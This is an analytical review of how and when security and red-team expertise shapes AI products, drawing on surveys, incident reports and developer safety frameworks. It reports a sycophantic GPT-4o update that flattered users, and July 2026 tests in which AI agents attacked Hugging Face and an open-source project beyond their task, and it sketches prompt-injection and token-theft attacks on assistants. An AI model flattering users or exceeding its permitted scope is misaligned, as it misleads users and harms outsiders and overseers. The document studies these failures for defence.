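Few interviews with red teamers at Western companies have been published. It is especially hard to find out about red teamers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. An early study, Inie, Stray and Derczynski's *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), interviewed people who attacked language models before the activity had a settled name. Four participants called it red teaming and six called it prompt engineering. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry to take part, and three agreed.

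Deng and colleagues reached 11 people in industry through their professional contacts, but the interviews after the test lasted only about ten minutes and mainly concerned the tool. Three participants wanted it to draw on unusual cases from past incidents that internal teams had collected. Two saw it as a cheap alternative when human testers were unavailable. These comments suggest that some companies keep useful records of failures and that some are short of testers. They also note that red teaming competes for time within product release cycles, but they cite earlier research for this, not the 11 participants.

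The interviews by Singh and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. One industry practitioner described the questions he would ask about a model: who helped make it, what it would connect to, what safeguards surrounded it, and whether someone could replace it with another version on a public download site. A team could answer most of these before building anything, but he did not say that companies consulted him early enough to influence the answers. The study does not name most participants' employers, so readers cannot tell how many worked for frontier developers. The interviews also took place before companies began to use AI agents widely.

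Confidentiality is one likely reason for the shortage of interviews. Developers commonly require outside red teamers to sign non-disclosure agreements so that they can share unfinished models without worrying about leaks. Several contractors told Singh and colleagues that these agreements made it harder to speak publicly about AI safety. They often chose not to report a problem to the company that had hired them, because they might later want to write about it and feared that, once they had reported it, writing about it would break the agreement.

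## Surveys of practitioners and security leaders, and records of security tests

Several organisations now survey security staff about AI every year, on a much larger scale than the interview studies. Their headline figures measure, for example, whether security staff took part in AI projects or whether a company checks AI tools before using them. They do not show at what stage someone who thinks like an attacker first saw a design.

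### Two academic surveys from before ChatGPT

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 83 people who worked with machine learning. In a pilot, 41 people from AI companies in eleven European countries and 32 students described in their own words the threats and defences they knew. The researchers used the answers to write a 25-question form that took about 11 minutes. It listed four attacks: poisoning, evasion (using adversarial examples), inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) and impersonation (making a model misidentify one person as another). The form briefly explained each attack so that people who knew it by a different name would recognise it.

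Even with this help, 24% of participants had never heard of any of the four. Securing their models was important to 65%, but these participants knew no more about the attacks than the rest. Asking only whether a company takes AI security seriously would therefore tell us little about whether anyone there could attack or defend a model. Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning, but not with academic education. Some participants, from companies of every size, said nobody was responsible for securing the models.

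In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners which attacks they had encountered and which they feared. Some had encountered evasion or poisoning, but respondents worried more about ordinary security threats such as botnets and poor access control. An organisation's size and industry did not predict whether it had encountered attacks on its models. Organisations that had encountered attacks, or expected to, had more defences in place. They may have added these defences in response, which is late for defences that depend on the system's architecture. Organisations with more defences may also notice more attacks.

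Participants who knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about specific attacks. This seems to contradict the earlier survey, in which knowledge and perceived importance were unrelated, but the questions were different. People can agree that security matters without knowing much about it, but they need some idea of what poisoning is to judge whether it threatens a particular product.

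The second survey probably makes the industry look better informed than it was. Just under 29% of participants said they knew about adversarial machine learning, but the researchers had recruited partly from an online community for a software library that defends models. The survey also missed nine people of the kind a study of preparedness most needs to reach, who declined after seeing the form because they felt they knew too little or thought the subject did not concern them.

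### Security teams in AI projects

The closest thing to a regular measure of consultation is a yearly survey by ISACA, a professional association for people in IT security, audit and risk management. It covers whether cybersecurity professionals or their teams took part in the "development, onboarding, or implementation of AI solutions", and whether they helped write their organisation's AI policy.

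| Survey | Respondents | Took part in AI projects | Helped write AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2024 | More than 1,800 | 29% | 35% |
| Worldwide, 2025 | More than 3,800 | 40% | 47% |
| Europe, 2026 | 494 | 54% | 60% |
| India, 2026 | 147 | 51% | 52% |

The 2024 survey, which the software company Adobe sponsored, became known for another figure, the 45% of respondents who reported no involvement. ISACA's *Nearly Half of Companies Exclude Cybersecurity Teams When Implementing AI Solutions* reports this figure, but its title goes further than the data, because the survey counted people, not companies, and some of those people may have worked where there was no AI project. The next year's announcement (ISACA, 2025) reported that the share who did take part had risen from 29% to 40%. The two figures for 2024 leave about a quarter of respondents unaccounted for, perhaps because they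 did not know.

The 54% figure is almost certainly European, so 29%, 40% and 54% probably do not form a single trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* presents 54% as a general figure, and the press release it comes from, ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink*, mentions 1,888 respondents around the world. But the release also reports that the share of organisations using AI to detect threats rose by eight points to 37%, so it must have been 29% in 2025. That matches the European figure in ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025), where the worldwide figure was 32%.

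The share of European respondents who took part in AI projects appears to have been 46% in 2025, which would make the latest rise about eight points instead of fourteen. In India the share rose from 46% to 51%, according to The New Indian Express' *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans*, but the 2026 survey had only 147 respondents there, so chance could easily explain the change. Security teams' involvement in AI projects has probably grown over the past two years, but more slowly than the three headline numbers suggest.

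Reported "involvement" may also be slight. "AI solutions" includes products that a security team buys for itself, so a team that installs an AI threat detector has helped implement AI even if it never saw the organisation's email assistant. "Onboarding" might mean sending a supplier a questionnaire a week before launch. "No involvement" is easier to interpret, because the people who gave that answer had not even approved a purchase.

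In all four surveys, more respondents had helped write AI policy than had taken part in AI projects, although in India the difference was only one percentage point. A company needs only one AI policy but may have dozens of AI projects, so a security team that writes the policy can easily have no part in most of the projects the policy covers.

In ISACA's European release, 71% of organisations had never practised responding to an AI-related incident, and only 3% had mature written instructions for one. ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), a separate poll of more than 3,400 people, found that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system. Respondents included auditors and privacy staff, who might not be expected to know. Still, a red team that finds the refund agent paying false claims needs to reach someone who can switch it off, and in many organisations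 it may be unclear who that is.

### Checks before deployment

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a much larger change. The share of organisations that said they had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them" rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. The 64% includes 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that review them only once. A single check is of limited use for a product like the refund agent, whose supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year.

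The years in the titles are slightly misleading. The Forum collected the newer answers between 25 August and 1 October 2025, so they are more than a year old. The newer edition used 804 respondents, up from 321 qualified respondents in the earlier one, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025).

The rise could have come from a change in who answered, even if no company had changed its practice. If 321 of the 804 newer respondents resembled the earlier group, about 119 of them (37%) would have said yes. For the total to reach 64%, about 396 of the other 483 (82%) would also have had to say yes. These newcomers would have to be more than twice as likely to have a process as the people the Forum had reached before. That is possible but seems unlikely, so at least part of the rise probably reflects a change in practice.

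CoinGeek's *Cyber fraud most pervasive global threat for CEOs* lists 316 heads of information security, 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives among the 804 survey respondents. Such executives usually know whether a process exists but are less likely to know how often project teams skip it. A company with a written procedure that nobody follows could truthfully say it has a process, which would be an example of policy-practice decoupling.

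How much the answer to the question shows about design depends on whether the company buys or builds its AI. A company that buys a finished assistant makes its main design decisions when it chooses the product and grants it permissions. A check before deployment can still influence both, especially if it happens before anyone signs the contract. A company that builds its own assistant has settled almost all of the design by the time it deploys. A "yes" could therefore mean early consultation at the first company and a last-minute inspection at the second.

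### Red teaming with AI and red teaming of AI

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveyed 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners for its 2026 report. SANS Institute's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (2026) reports that red teaming rose from 33% to 61% in a year. The 61% are practitioners who use AI as a tool in red team work, and the target may be an ordinary network with no AI in it, so the figure does not show that most organisations attack their own AI systems.

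Of the practitioners surveyed, 76% had a role in governing their organisation's AI, but more than half said there was no formal audit framework to support it. A security engineer in that position may sit on an AI committee without an agreed procedure for examining a system or a standard for rejecting one. SANS sells training and recommends more of it, and the survey's sponsors include Google, Microsoft and several companies that sell security products.

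### Expertise or money

Pentera, which sells software that tests customers' defences by automating attacks on their systems, published a survey in 2026 of 300 senior security leaders in the United States, including heads of security. Ryan Dory, who works for Pentera, reported the main results in The Hacker News. The leaders' most common obstacles to securing AI were a lack of in-house expertise (50%), limited knowledge of where their organisation used AI (48%) and a shortage of security tools made for AI (36%). Only 17% named budget constraints as a primary concern.

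With 300 respondents, the difference between 50% and 48% is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between expertise and budget is far too large to be chance. Dory concludes from this gap that many organisations are willing to invest and lack only the skills. Dory has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it hopes to sell to these organisations, and other surveys cast doubt on it. In the technology consultancy ISG's *Cybersecurity Study 2026* (2026), 58% of respondents said their security budgets were too small to deal with AI-related risks. In ISACA's European survey, 55% called their teams underfunded.

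These results can all be correct. A security leader may consider the budget too small but not list it among the main obstacles, because there is nobody suitable to hire. Expertise also costs money, as one developer in the Upwork interviews pointed out, so a leader who can't afford specialists could reasonably report either a lack of budget or a lack of expertise.

Surveys that ask only security leaders how often teams consult them are likely to overstate the figure, because leaders cannot report being left out of projects they do not know about. In Pentera's survey, 67% of leaders said they had limited visibility of where AI was in use, and none claimed to have a complete view.

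### What Cobalt's testers find

Cobalt sells penetration tests and publishes statistics from them. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* describes Cobalt's 2026 report, which draws on five years of test records and a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners. Test records have an advantage over questionnaires because they don't rely on companies to describe their own security accurately. However, they cover only companies that pay for a test, which may be more careful than most.

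About one in three findings from tests of AI systems was high risk, compared with about one in eight for other systems. Cobalt gives the ratio as 2.7 and says it has held for two years. The ratio compares the share of findings that are serious, not the number of serious flaws in each system. If testers found six flaws in an email assistant, two of them serious, and 24 in an old online shop, three of them serious, the assistant's high-risk share would be 2.7 times the shop's, but the shop would have more serious flaws. AI systems may well be more dangerous than other software, since they can have all the usual weaknesses as well as prompt injection, but this ratio alone does not show that they are.

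Cobalt's customers had resolved 38.4% of the serious findings in AI systems, the lowest rate for any type of system that Cobalt tests, although the rate had nearly doubled in a year. The report gives three reasons for the slow repairs: few people understand both security and AI, some flaws are in a model that only its supplier can change, and most AI projects are too new to have mature security processes. Better staffing would not solve the second problem, although a company can often limit what a flawed model can do.

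The age of the findings could also lower the rate. AI projects are new, so a larger share of their findings are probably recent, and a flaw reported last week has had little time to be repaired. The median time to close a finding nearly doubled over the same year. Help Net Security interprets this as a sign that teams are taking on harder cases. Teams might also be working through old findings. Closing a flaw that has been open for 200 days raises the median, even though it makes the company safer.

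Cobalt's survey also asked whether companies met their own deadlines for fixing flaws. More than half of security leaders said they consistently did, but only about one in seven practitioners said the same, a gap of 42 percentage points. Joe Brinkley, Cobalt's head of offensive security research, explains that leaders may see a compliance score on a dashboard while engineers see a long list of alerts, many of which attackers could never exploit. The two groups may not have worked for the same companies, but a gap this large is a good reason to distrust any figure on remediation that comes only from executives.

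Most of Cobalt's respondents also expected the security team to be blamed internally for a major AI incident. If they are right, many security teams would be blamed for systems whose design they may never have seen.

Cobalt and Pentera each chose to ask about a problem that they offer to solve. Cobalt, which sells testing by people, reports that 78% of teams had seen automated scanners miss critical flaws, and it recommends human-led tests for every AI application. Pentera, which sells automated testing, stresses how few organisations have the skills to assess AI risks themselves. Both observations may still be accurate.

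### How one company can fit all the figures

In a hypothetical case, a company buys an AI threat detector for its security team and builds an AI email assistant for everyone else. The project team shows the assistant to a security engineer the day before launch. The engineer, who has never tried a prompt injection, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Three months later, an outside tester gets the assistant to forward the contents of a mailbox, and the flaw is still unfixed at the end of the year.

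A company could be represented accurately in all of these surveys and test records even if nobody thought about attackers while the team was deciding what its AI assistant could do. If its security team took part in implementing AI, ISACA could count it among the 54%. If the company assessed a tool before deploying it, it would be in the World Economic Forum's 64%. Its head of security might tell Pentera that lack of expertise is an obstacle, and Cobalt would record an unresolved finding.

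The survey results differ so much because ISACA and the Forum asked different people about different events. ISACA surveyed security staff, the Forum relied heavily on executives, and neither surveyed many of the engineers who build AI systems. Comparing the 54% with the 64% therefore cannot show whether companies are better at involving security staff or at checking tools.

### Why test records cannot date the first consultation

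A record of a security test can contain the flaw, its severity, and the dates it was found and fixed. It need not mention a conversation about the design a year earlier, before there was anything to test. The test results are a poor guide to whether that conversation took place, because early security advice can make a company's record look worse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two shops build refund agents. The first consults a security specialist before deciding on permissions, and removes most of the dangerous routes before building the agent. Testers later find two serious flaws and the shop fixes one, so its resolution rate is 50%. The second shop consults nobody until the test, which finds ten serious flaws. Many are simple mistakes, and the shop quickly fixes eight, so its rate is 80%. Ranking by resolution rate would put the second shop first, even though it was less prepared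 and still has two serious flaws to the first shop's one.

Cobalt's survey includes one result about timing, which is that over the past year fewer companies tested their language models as part of a regular programme and more tested them reactively. Cobalt attributes the change to newcomers, who often begin by testing reactively. This result cannot show who advised on the design, because even a regular programme may start only once the product is finished.

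### A question that would measure consultation

A survey could measure consultation more directly by asking about the last AI system the organisation put into use, excluding tools the security team bought for itself. Specifying the system would stop respondents from choosing the project they are proudest of. The survey would need to ask when the team decided what the system could access, when someone trained to think about attackers first commented on it, and what the team changed as a result.

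The researchers should put these questions separately to a developer and a security engineer from the same project, because leaders and practitioners answered Cobalt's questions so differently. Dated design documents and meeting notes would help if the two remember events differently. If nothing changed after the consultation, the researchers would also need to find out why, since the specialist may have judged the design sound or may have objected and been ignored.

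## Case reports of late or overruled warnings

Surveys have not recorded when a team first consulted someone who thinks like an attacker, but the history of a single product sometimes does. Five cases from 2024 to 2026 have enough public documentation to compare what someone decided, whom they consulted beforehand, who gave a warning, who could act on it, and what changed. A failure does not prove that security staff were absent, because they may have missed the problem or raised it and been overruled.

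### Recall before and after outside criticism

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of a new line of Windows computers. Recall takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds and runs AI on the computer to make the snapshots searchable, so people can find a web page or slide they half remember. The computers and a preview of Recall were due on 18 June.

The trouble came from a design decision about how to store this record of almost everything a person had looked at. *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*, published that June, reports that someone without administrator rights could access the screenshots of any user on a PC, and that Recall did little or nothing to remove sensitive information from them.

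This flaw has little to do with AI. Any security engineer who saw the design would probably have asked which other programs could open the stored data, but no public record shows whether anyone did. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) mentions early internal testing only to describe how people liked to use the feature. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2024) wrote that Recall had been a tightly guarded secret during development and appeared not to have gone through any security-by-design review. They may be right, since fewer people get the chance to question a secret project. But a review that missed the problem, or one that managers overruled, could have led to the same product.

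The warning on record came from outsiders, and Microsoft acted on it quickly. On 7 June it announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and that users would have to sign in through Windows Hello, which can recognise a face or fingerprint, to see their snapshots. It also encrypted the search index. Microsoft kept the release date at first, but six days later it dropped the date and said that volunteers who test early versions of Windows would get Recall first.

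On the day of that second announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was testifying in Congress about earlier break-ins at the company. The hearing transcript, *A Cascade of Security Failures* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), records him defending Recall as an unfinished product on which Microsoft was still taking feedback, and saying that nobody designing technology should assume they have all the answers. He had a point, because the criticism arrived before any customer had the feature. But the criticism could begin only after Microsoft had announced Recall, about four weeks before the planned release, and by then the company could no longer change the design without embarrassment.

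Speaking about Microsoft in general, Smith also said that hiring so many security specialists had let other employees think they could leave security entirely to them. This could explain why a company with many specialists might fail to use them. In May, the month Recall was announced, Microsoft's chief executive had told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. That instruction can hardly have influenced Recall's first design, which was about to be unveiled.

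The redesign took until September. SecurityWeek's *Controversial Windows Recall AI Search Tool Returns With Proof-of-Presence Encryption, Data Isolation* quotes David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, who said the company had never built anything so significant on users' own computers. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explains how it works:

1. Recall encrypts each snapshot with a key that the computer's security chip protects.
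2. Only code inside an enclave, an area of memory that even an administrator cannot read, can decrypt the snapshots.
3. The user proves they are present through Windows Hello before searching.
4. The search window sits outside the enclave. The design treats it as untrusted, so it receives only the results the user asked for.
5. After a time the permission expires and the user has to sign in again.

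Microsoft adds that its own offensive security team spent months reviewing the design and attacking the feature, and that an outside firm did a separate review. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing that adversarial advice changed the design of an AI product, but Microsoft does not say when the reviews began or name anything the reviewers changed. The reviewers may have proposed the enclave or tested it after the engineers had chosen it. Either way, they were working on a second design, which Microsoft made because the first had failed in public.

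Disagreement over Recall's security continued after the reviews. Microsoft had said Recall's new design would restrict malware that tries to "ride along" when a user signs in. Windows Central reported that in 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah built a tool that does this. The tool waits for the user to sign in, or prompts them to, and then reads what Recall unlocks. It can also grab the most recent snapshots and delete the whole database without any sign-in. Hagenah told Microsoft on 6 March, and on 3 April the company classified the issue as "not a vulnerability".

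Unusually, the public record shows who gave the warning, who received it and how long the answer took. Microsoft's answer is open to dispute. The company could reasonably accept the risk, because malware already running under someone's account can usually read much of what that person can read. But Recall gives such malware far more data to steal than it would find on most computers.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

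Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A developer can use it to link the email assistant to a calendar or a customer database without writing a new connection for each. The program that offers the tool or data is called a server, and the program that uses it is called a client.

A server with private data needs authorisation, a way to check that a client has the owner's permission. The usual method on the web is OAuth, in which the owner approves the request and the client receives a token, a kind of limited key, instead of a password. The first revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 5 November 2024, lacked a full authorisation framework. The protocol's changelog of March 2025 records the addition of one, nearly five months later.

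| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A framework using OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for; a page of security best practices |
| November 2025 | Clients can ask for further permissions as they need them |
| 2026 | Further hardening, with the final version planned for 28 July |

According to the June 2025 changelog, its main change is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Suppose the email assistant connects to its owner's mail server and to a weather server run by an attacker. If the attacker tricks the assistant into handing over a token that works on the mail server, they can read the owner's mail. The client now has to name the server each token is intended for, so a token for the weather server no longer works on the mail server. The protocol exists to connect to programs that other people have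 written, so someone who thinks like an attacker would probably have raised the risk of hostile servers early on.

The changelogs do not show whether someone did. They give a public proposal number for most changes, so anyone can trace how the standard developed after its release, but they do not name the people who reviewed the first revision before it was released. A security specialist may have asked for authorisation in 2024 and agreed to postpone it.

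Waiting to specify a sign-in procedure was reasonable for servers that run on the user's own computer, which have less need of one. Under a later Model Context Protocol draft, developers of these local connections should take credentials from the computer's environment instead of using OAuth. However, the first revision already supported connections over HTTP, the web's protocol, so its designers had provided for remote servers too. Developers of those servers had to devise their own protection or do without.

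The draft also makes authorisation optional. That is sensible for a weather server, which has no private data to protect, but it means that a server can comply with the standard and still let anyone in. A team that connects its refund agent to the shop's payment system has to notice this itself. Zhang and colleagues interviewed independent developers in China, some of whom assumed that reputable services were secure. A team that assumed the same of a well-known standard would leave the payment system open.

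The later history suggests that a standard's early omissions need not be permanent. Its maintainers added authorisation within months, and by the November 2025 changelog they had revised it twice more. The Border Gateway Protocol, by contrast, stayed insecure because too much depended on it. But the repairs made work for teams already running servers. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to other companies, told them to use the ten weeks before the final 2026 version to migrate. An earlier decision might have spared those teams this work, most of which did not fall on the people who made the decision.

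### GPT-4o: testers' unease against favourable numbers

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was a behavioural failure with no attacker or security breach, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the company heard its own experts' concerns and released the update anyway.

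The design decision concerned reward signals, which score a model's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring answers. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

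Before a launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that this one felt slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance. But this research was not yet part of the launch process, which included no test for sycophancy.

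The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it because of those users' reactions, and a week later described this as "the wrong call". It has not named the people who made the decision or said whether any tester asked for a delay.

The user trial was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI judges such trials partly by how often people press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the good result was partly a sign that the training had worked as intended. The testers' unease was vaguer but less dependent on the training.

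Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling its testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it did not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about the others. If they had raised similar concerns about four updates that turned out well, a manager would have had some reason to discount the fifth complaint. A more specific warning would have been harder to discount. If a tester had written that the model praised an obviously bad business plan in six out of ten conversations, the manager could have repeated the test and compared the result with the previous version.

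The testers also had less formal power than other reviewers. Safety tests, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, could block a launch, but OpenAI had used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block launches. After the episode, it promised to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers. These changes let the testers' judgement count in launch decisions, although OpenAI set no standard for how much unease was enough to stop a launch.

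OpenAI could repair the model quickly because it still had the previous version. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about a day. Users had already been exposed to the problem by then, and OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's use at 500 million people a week.

### Test environments in July 2026

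Organisations that specialise in testing AI also make design decisions when they choose what a model can reach during a test. In July 2026, two cybersecurity evaluations affected people outside the organisations running them. In one, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), affected a real open-source software project.

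According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the tests in its own research environment and deliberately gave the models internet access, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters, which it could do as a trusted testing partner. Both choices were common practice in such evaluations, so a colleague from another laboratory might not have objected to either.

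AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it now admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Few organisations have more staff who think about attacks on and by AI systems. AISI also used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it already had the skills and the tool it needed.

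The advice to review a system when someone asks for a new permission would not have prompted a review at AISI, because the permission was already there and only the models had changed. A shop that gives its refund agent a fixed set of permissions could have the same problem when its supplier replaces the model. A newer model may resist prompt injection better but also be able to do more with the same permissions. The shop therefore needs to repeat the review when either the model or the permissions change.

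The first recorded warning came from AISI's security team on 28 July, three days after the activity began, when its general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the evaluation as it ran. But the people who received the alert had the authority to stop the tests, and within an hour they had ended every run.

AISI also found faults in the test itself. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route, and the instructions did not forbid the models from using the internet against outsiders. The institute had not thought such a rule necessary for models with alignment training.

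AISI's changes matched these faults fairly closely. It began building network controls into its cyber tests, and staff must now justify internet access each time instead of receiving it by default. It also began introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, and checking that tasks can be solved as intended. Open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing by October, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) wrote that month that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. David C gives designers much the same advice about prompt injection.

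Anthropic also had incidents, but with a different cause. It reported that a misconfiguration had connected its model to the open internet during tests that were supposed to run in a simulation without internet access. A reviewer could have questioned the internet access in AISI's plan, but reading Anthropic's plan would not have revealed the problem, because the plan was sound and the environment did not match it. Finding the error required someone to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before the test began.

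The main outside account of the Hugging Face incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They investigated the agents, as the title indicates, so their findings are a poor guide to who at OpenAI had designed the test environment, who had reviewed it and whether anyone had objected. OpenAI adopted new review rules later in 2026, but these do not establish who had approved the old arrangement.

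METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would examine which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would work, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For its own incidents, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks and wide access to records, and let employees share confidential information. Investigators with that much access could also ask who approved the test environment and check the answer against dated documents.

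### Why the record consists mostly of failures

The share of these products that had an early adversarial review would be weak evidence of whether such reviews prevent failures, even if the record were complete, because the sample includes only failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 AI projects have no early review, 200 have one, and a tenth of each group fails publicly. Of the 100 failures, 80% would have lacked an early review, even though the reviews made no difference.

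If early review halved the failure rate, there would be 80 failures without a review and 10 with one, so the share of failures without a review would rise from 80% to 89%. Five cases are too few to detect that difference. Researchers would need to know how many projects succeeded with and without early review, but teams rarely publish the design history of successful projects.

When early security advice succeeds, there may be almost nothing to publish. If a reviewer persuades a shop not to give its refund agent payment credentials, the false refunds never happen, and the shop has no reason to announce that it once considered a riskier plan. The only evidence might be a line in meeting notes. Documented cases of early advice changing an AI design are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that such advice is rare or useless.

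Some failures are also more likely than others to become public. Recall and ChatGPT were well-known consumer products, and AISI's test affected outsiders, whom the institute then had to contact. A company that overrules its red team on an internal tool can usually keep that private unless someone talks. The managers in the weather-software case are known only through an interview with a tester.

An older dispute at Microsoft, about ordinary software, became public because Andrew Harris, a former employee, spoke to reporters. TechTarget's *Congress grills Microsoft president over security failures* summarises his claim that the company dismissed his warnings about a serious flaw for financial reasons. Russian hackers later used the flaw. When members of Congress raised the story, Smith, Microsoft's president, replied that the weakness lay in an industry-wide standard and asked for time to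 look into the details.

The organisations involved wrote many of these accounts themselves, and such accounts can make a correction look like part of the original plan. Smith told Congress that Microsoft had designed Recall to be off by default, but TechTarget pointed out that the company had introduced it as a feature users would have to turn off. The switch to off by default was the most important change that outside criticism had produced, and a reader who had only Smith's testimony would not have known that it was a change.

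Outside investigators reduce this problem but do not remove it. METR depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could redact the report. METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. As in the interviews with builders, admissions deserve more trust than assurances, so AISI's admission that it had failed to revisit an old judgement is more credible than Microsoft's assurance that it designed Recall with security in mind.

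## What developers' documents, laws and standards say about who is consulted

Public accounts of AI failures seldom name the people who reviewed the first design, but companies' published procedures and laws can show who was expected or legally required to review it. Developers, governments and standards bodies have produced many such documents since 2023. Most of the duties in them begin once a model exists, although some developers started to move reviews ahead of training in late 2026.

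### Red teams at Google and Microsoft

Google runs an AI red team alongside its older security red team. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes the AI team's work, drawing on Fabian's experience as the company's director of red teaming. The testers start from a threat model and compare it with recent research and the places where Google is adding AI, which helps them separate practical attacks from theoretical ones. If an attack needs a foothold inside Google, the two red teams may work together to get one. The AI testers use made-up accounts instead of real customer data, and they log everything they do so that the blue team can later check what it missed.

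This joint work combines skills that Sinha and colleagues rarely found together in published papers. Most of it concerns finished or nearly finished products. Fabian and Rosenblatt believe that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only when a model is part of a product and can act. If so, whoever connects the model to a mailbox or a front-door lock creates much of the risk. Google's testers share their results with the teams concerned to inform later development and spending, so a test of one product may improve the design of the next.

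Fabian and Rosenblatt do not say who the red team reports to or whether it can delay a launch. They wrote the article as advice for other security teams, so Google may well have settled both points internally.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's red team tests products and leaves the fixes to the product teams. In 2023, a Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI decided whether to release the most capable models. OpenAI said at the time that the board covered deployment, not earlier steps such as whether to train a model of a certain size. The first model the board reviewed was GPT-4.

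### Who can stop a release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group works from reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A red teamer who wants to stop a release therefore has to convince the advisory group, which has to convince the leadership.

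OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI commits to testing the models the framework covers before deployment, and to withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Expert red teaming serves as additional evidence for judging whether a model has become dangerous. The commitment on consultation is weaker, since OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which does not oblige it to consult any.

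In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages:

1. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sealed environments.
2. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work.
3. In external deployment, it becomes available to people outside.

A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The review before staff use is an important addition to the usual check before release, because an agent can do harm while only its developer is using it, as the incidents of July 2026 showed. OpenAI also red-teams the sealed environments continuously, using teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and the board committee oversees them. OpenAI reports that it has held back models, including GPT‑6.1 Astra, when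 it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer received test results and decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. Before such a model's general release, an internal governance body must accept a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough.

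| Developer | When red teams enter | Who receives the findings | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mostly when a model is part of a product | The teams concerned | For the most dangerous capabilities, a governance body |
| Microsoft | When there is a product to attack | The product team | In 2023, for the most capable models, the board shared with OpenAI |
| OpenAI | From training onwards | The Safety Advisory Group, through reports | The company's leadership |
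| Anthropic | From training onwards | In 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | In 2025, the same two people |

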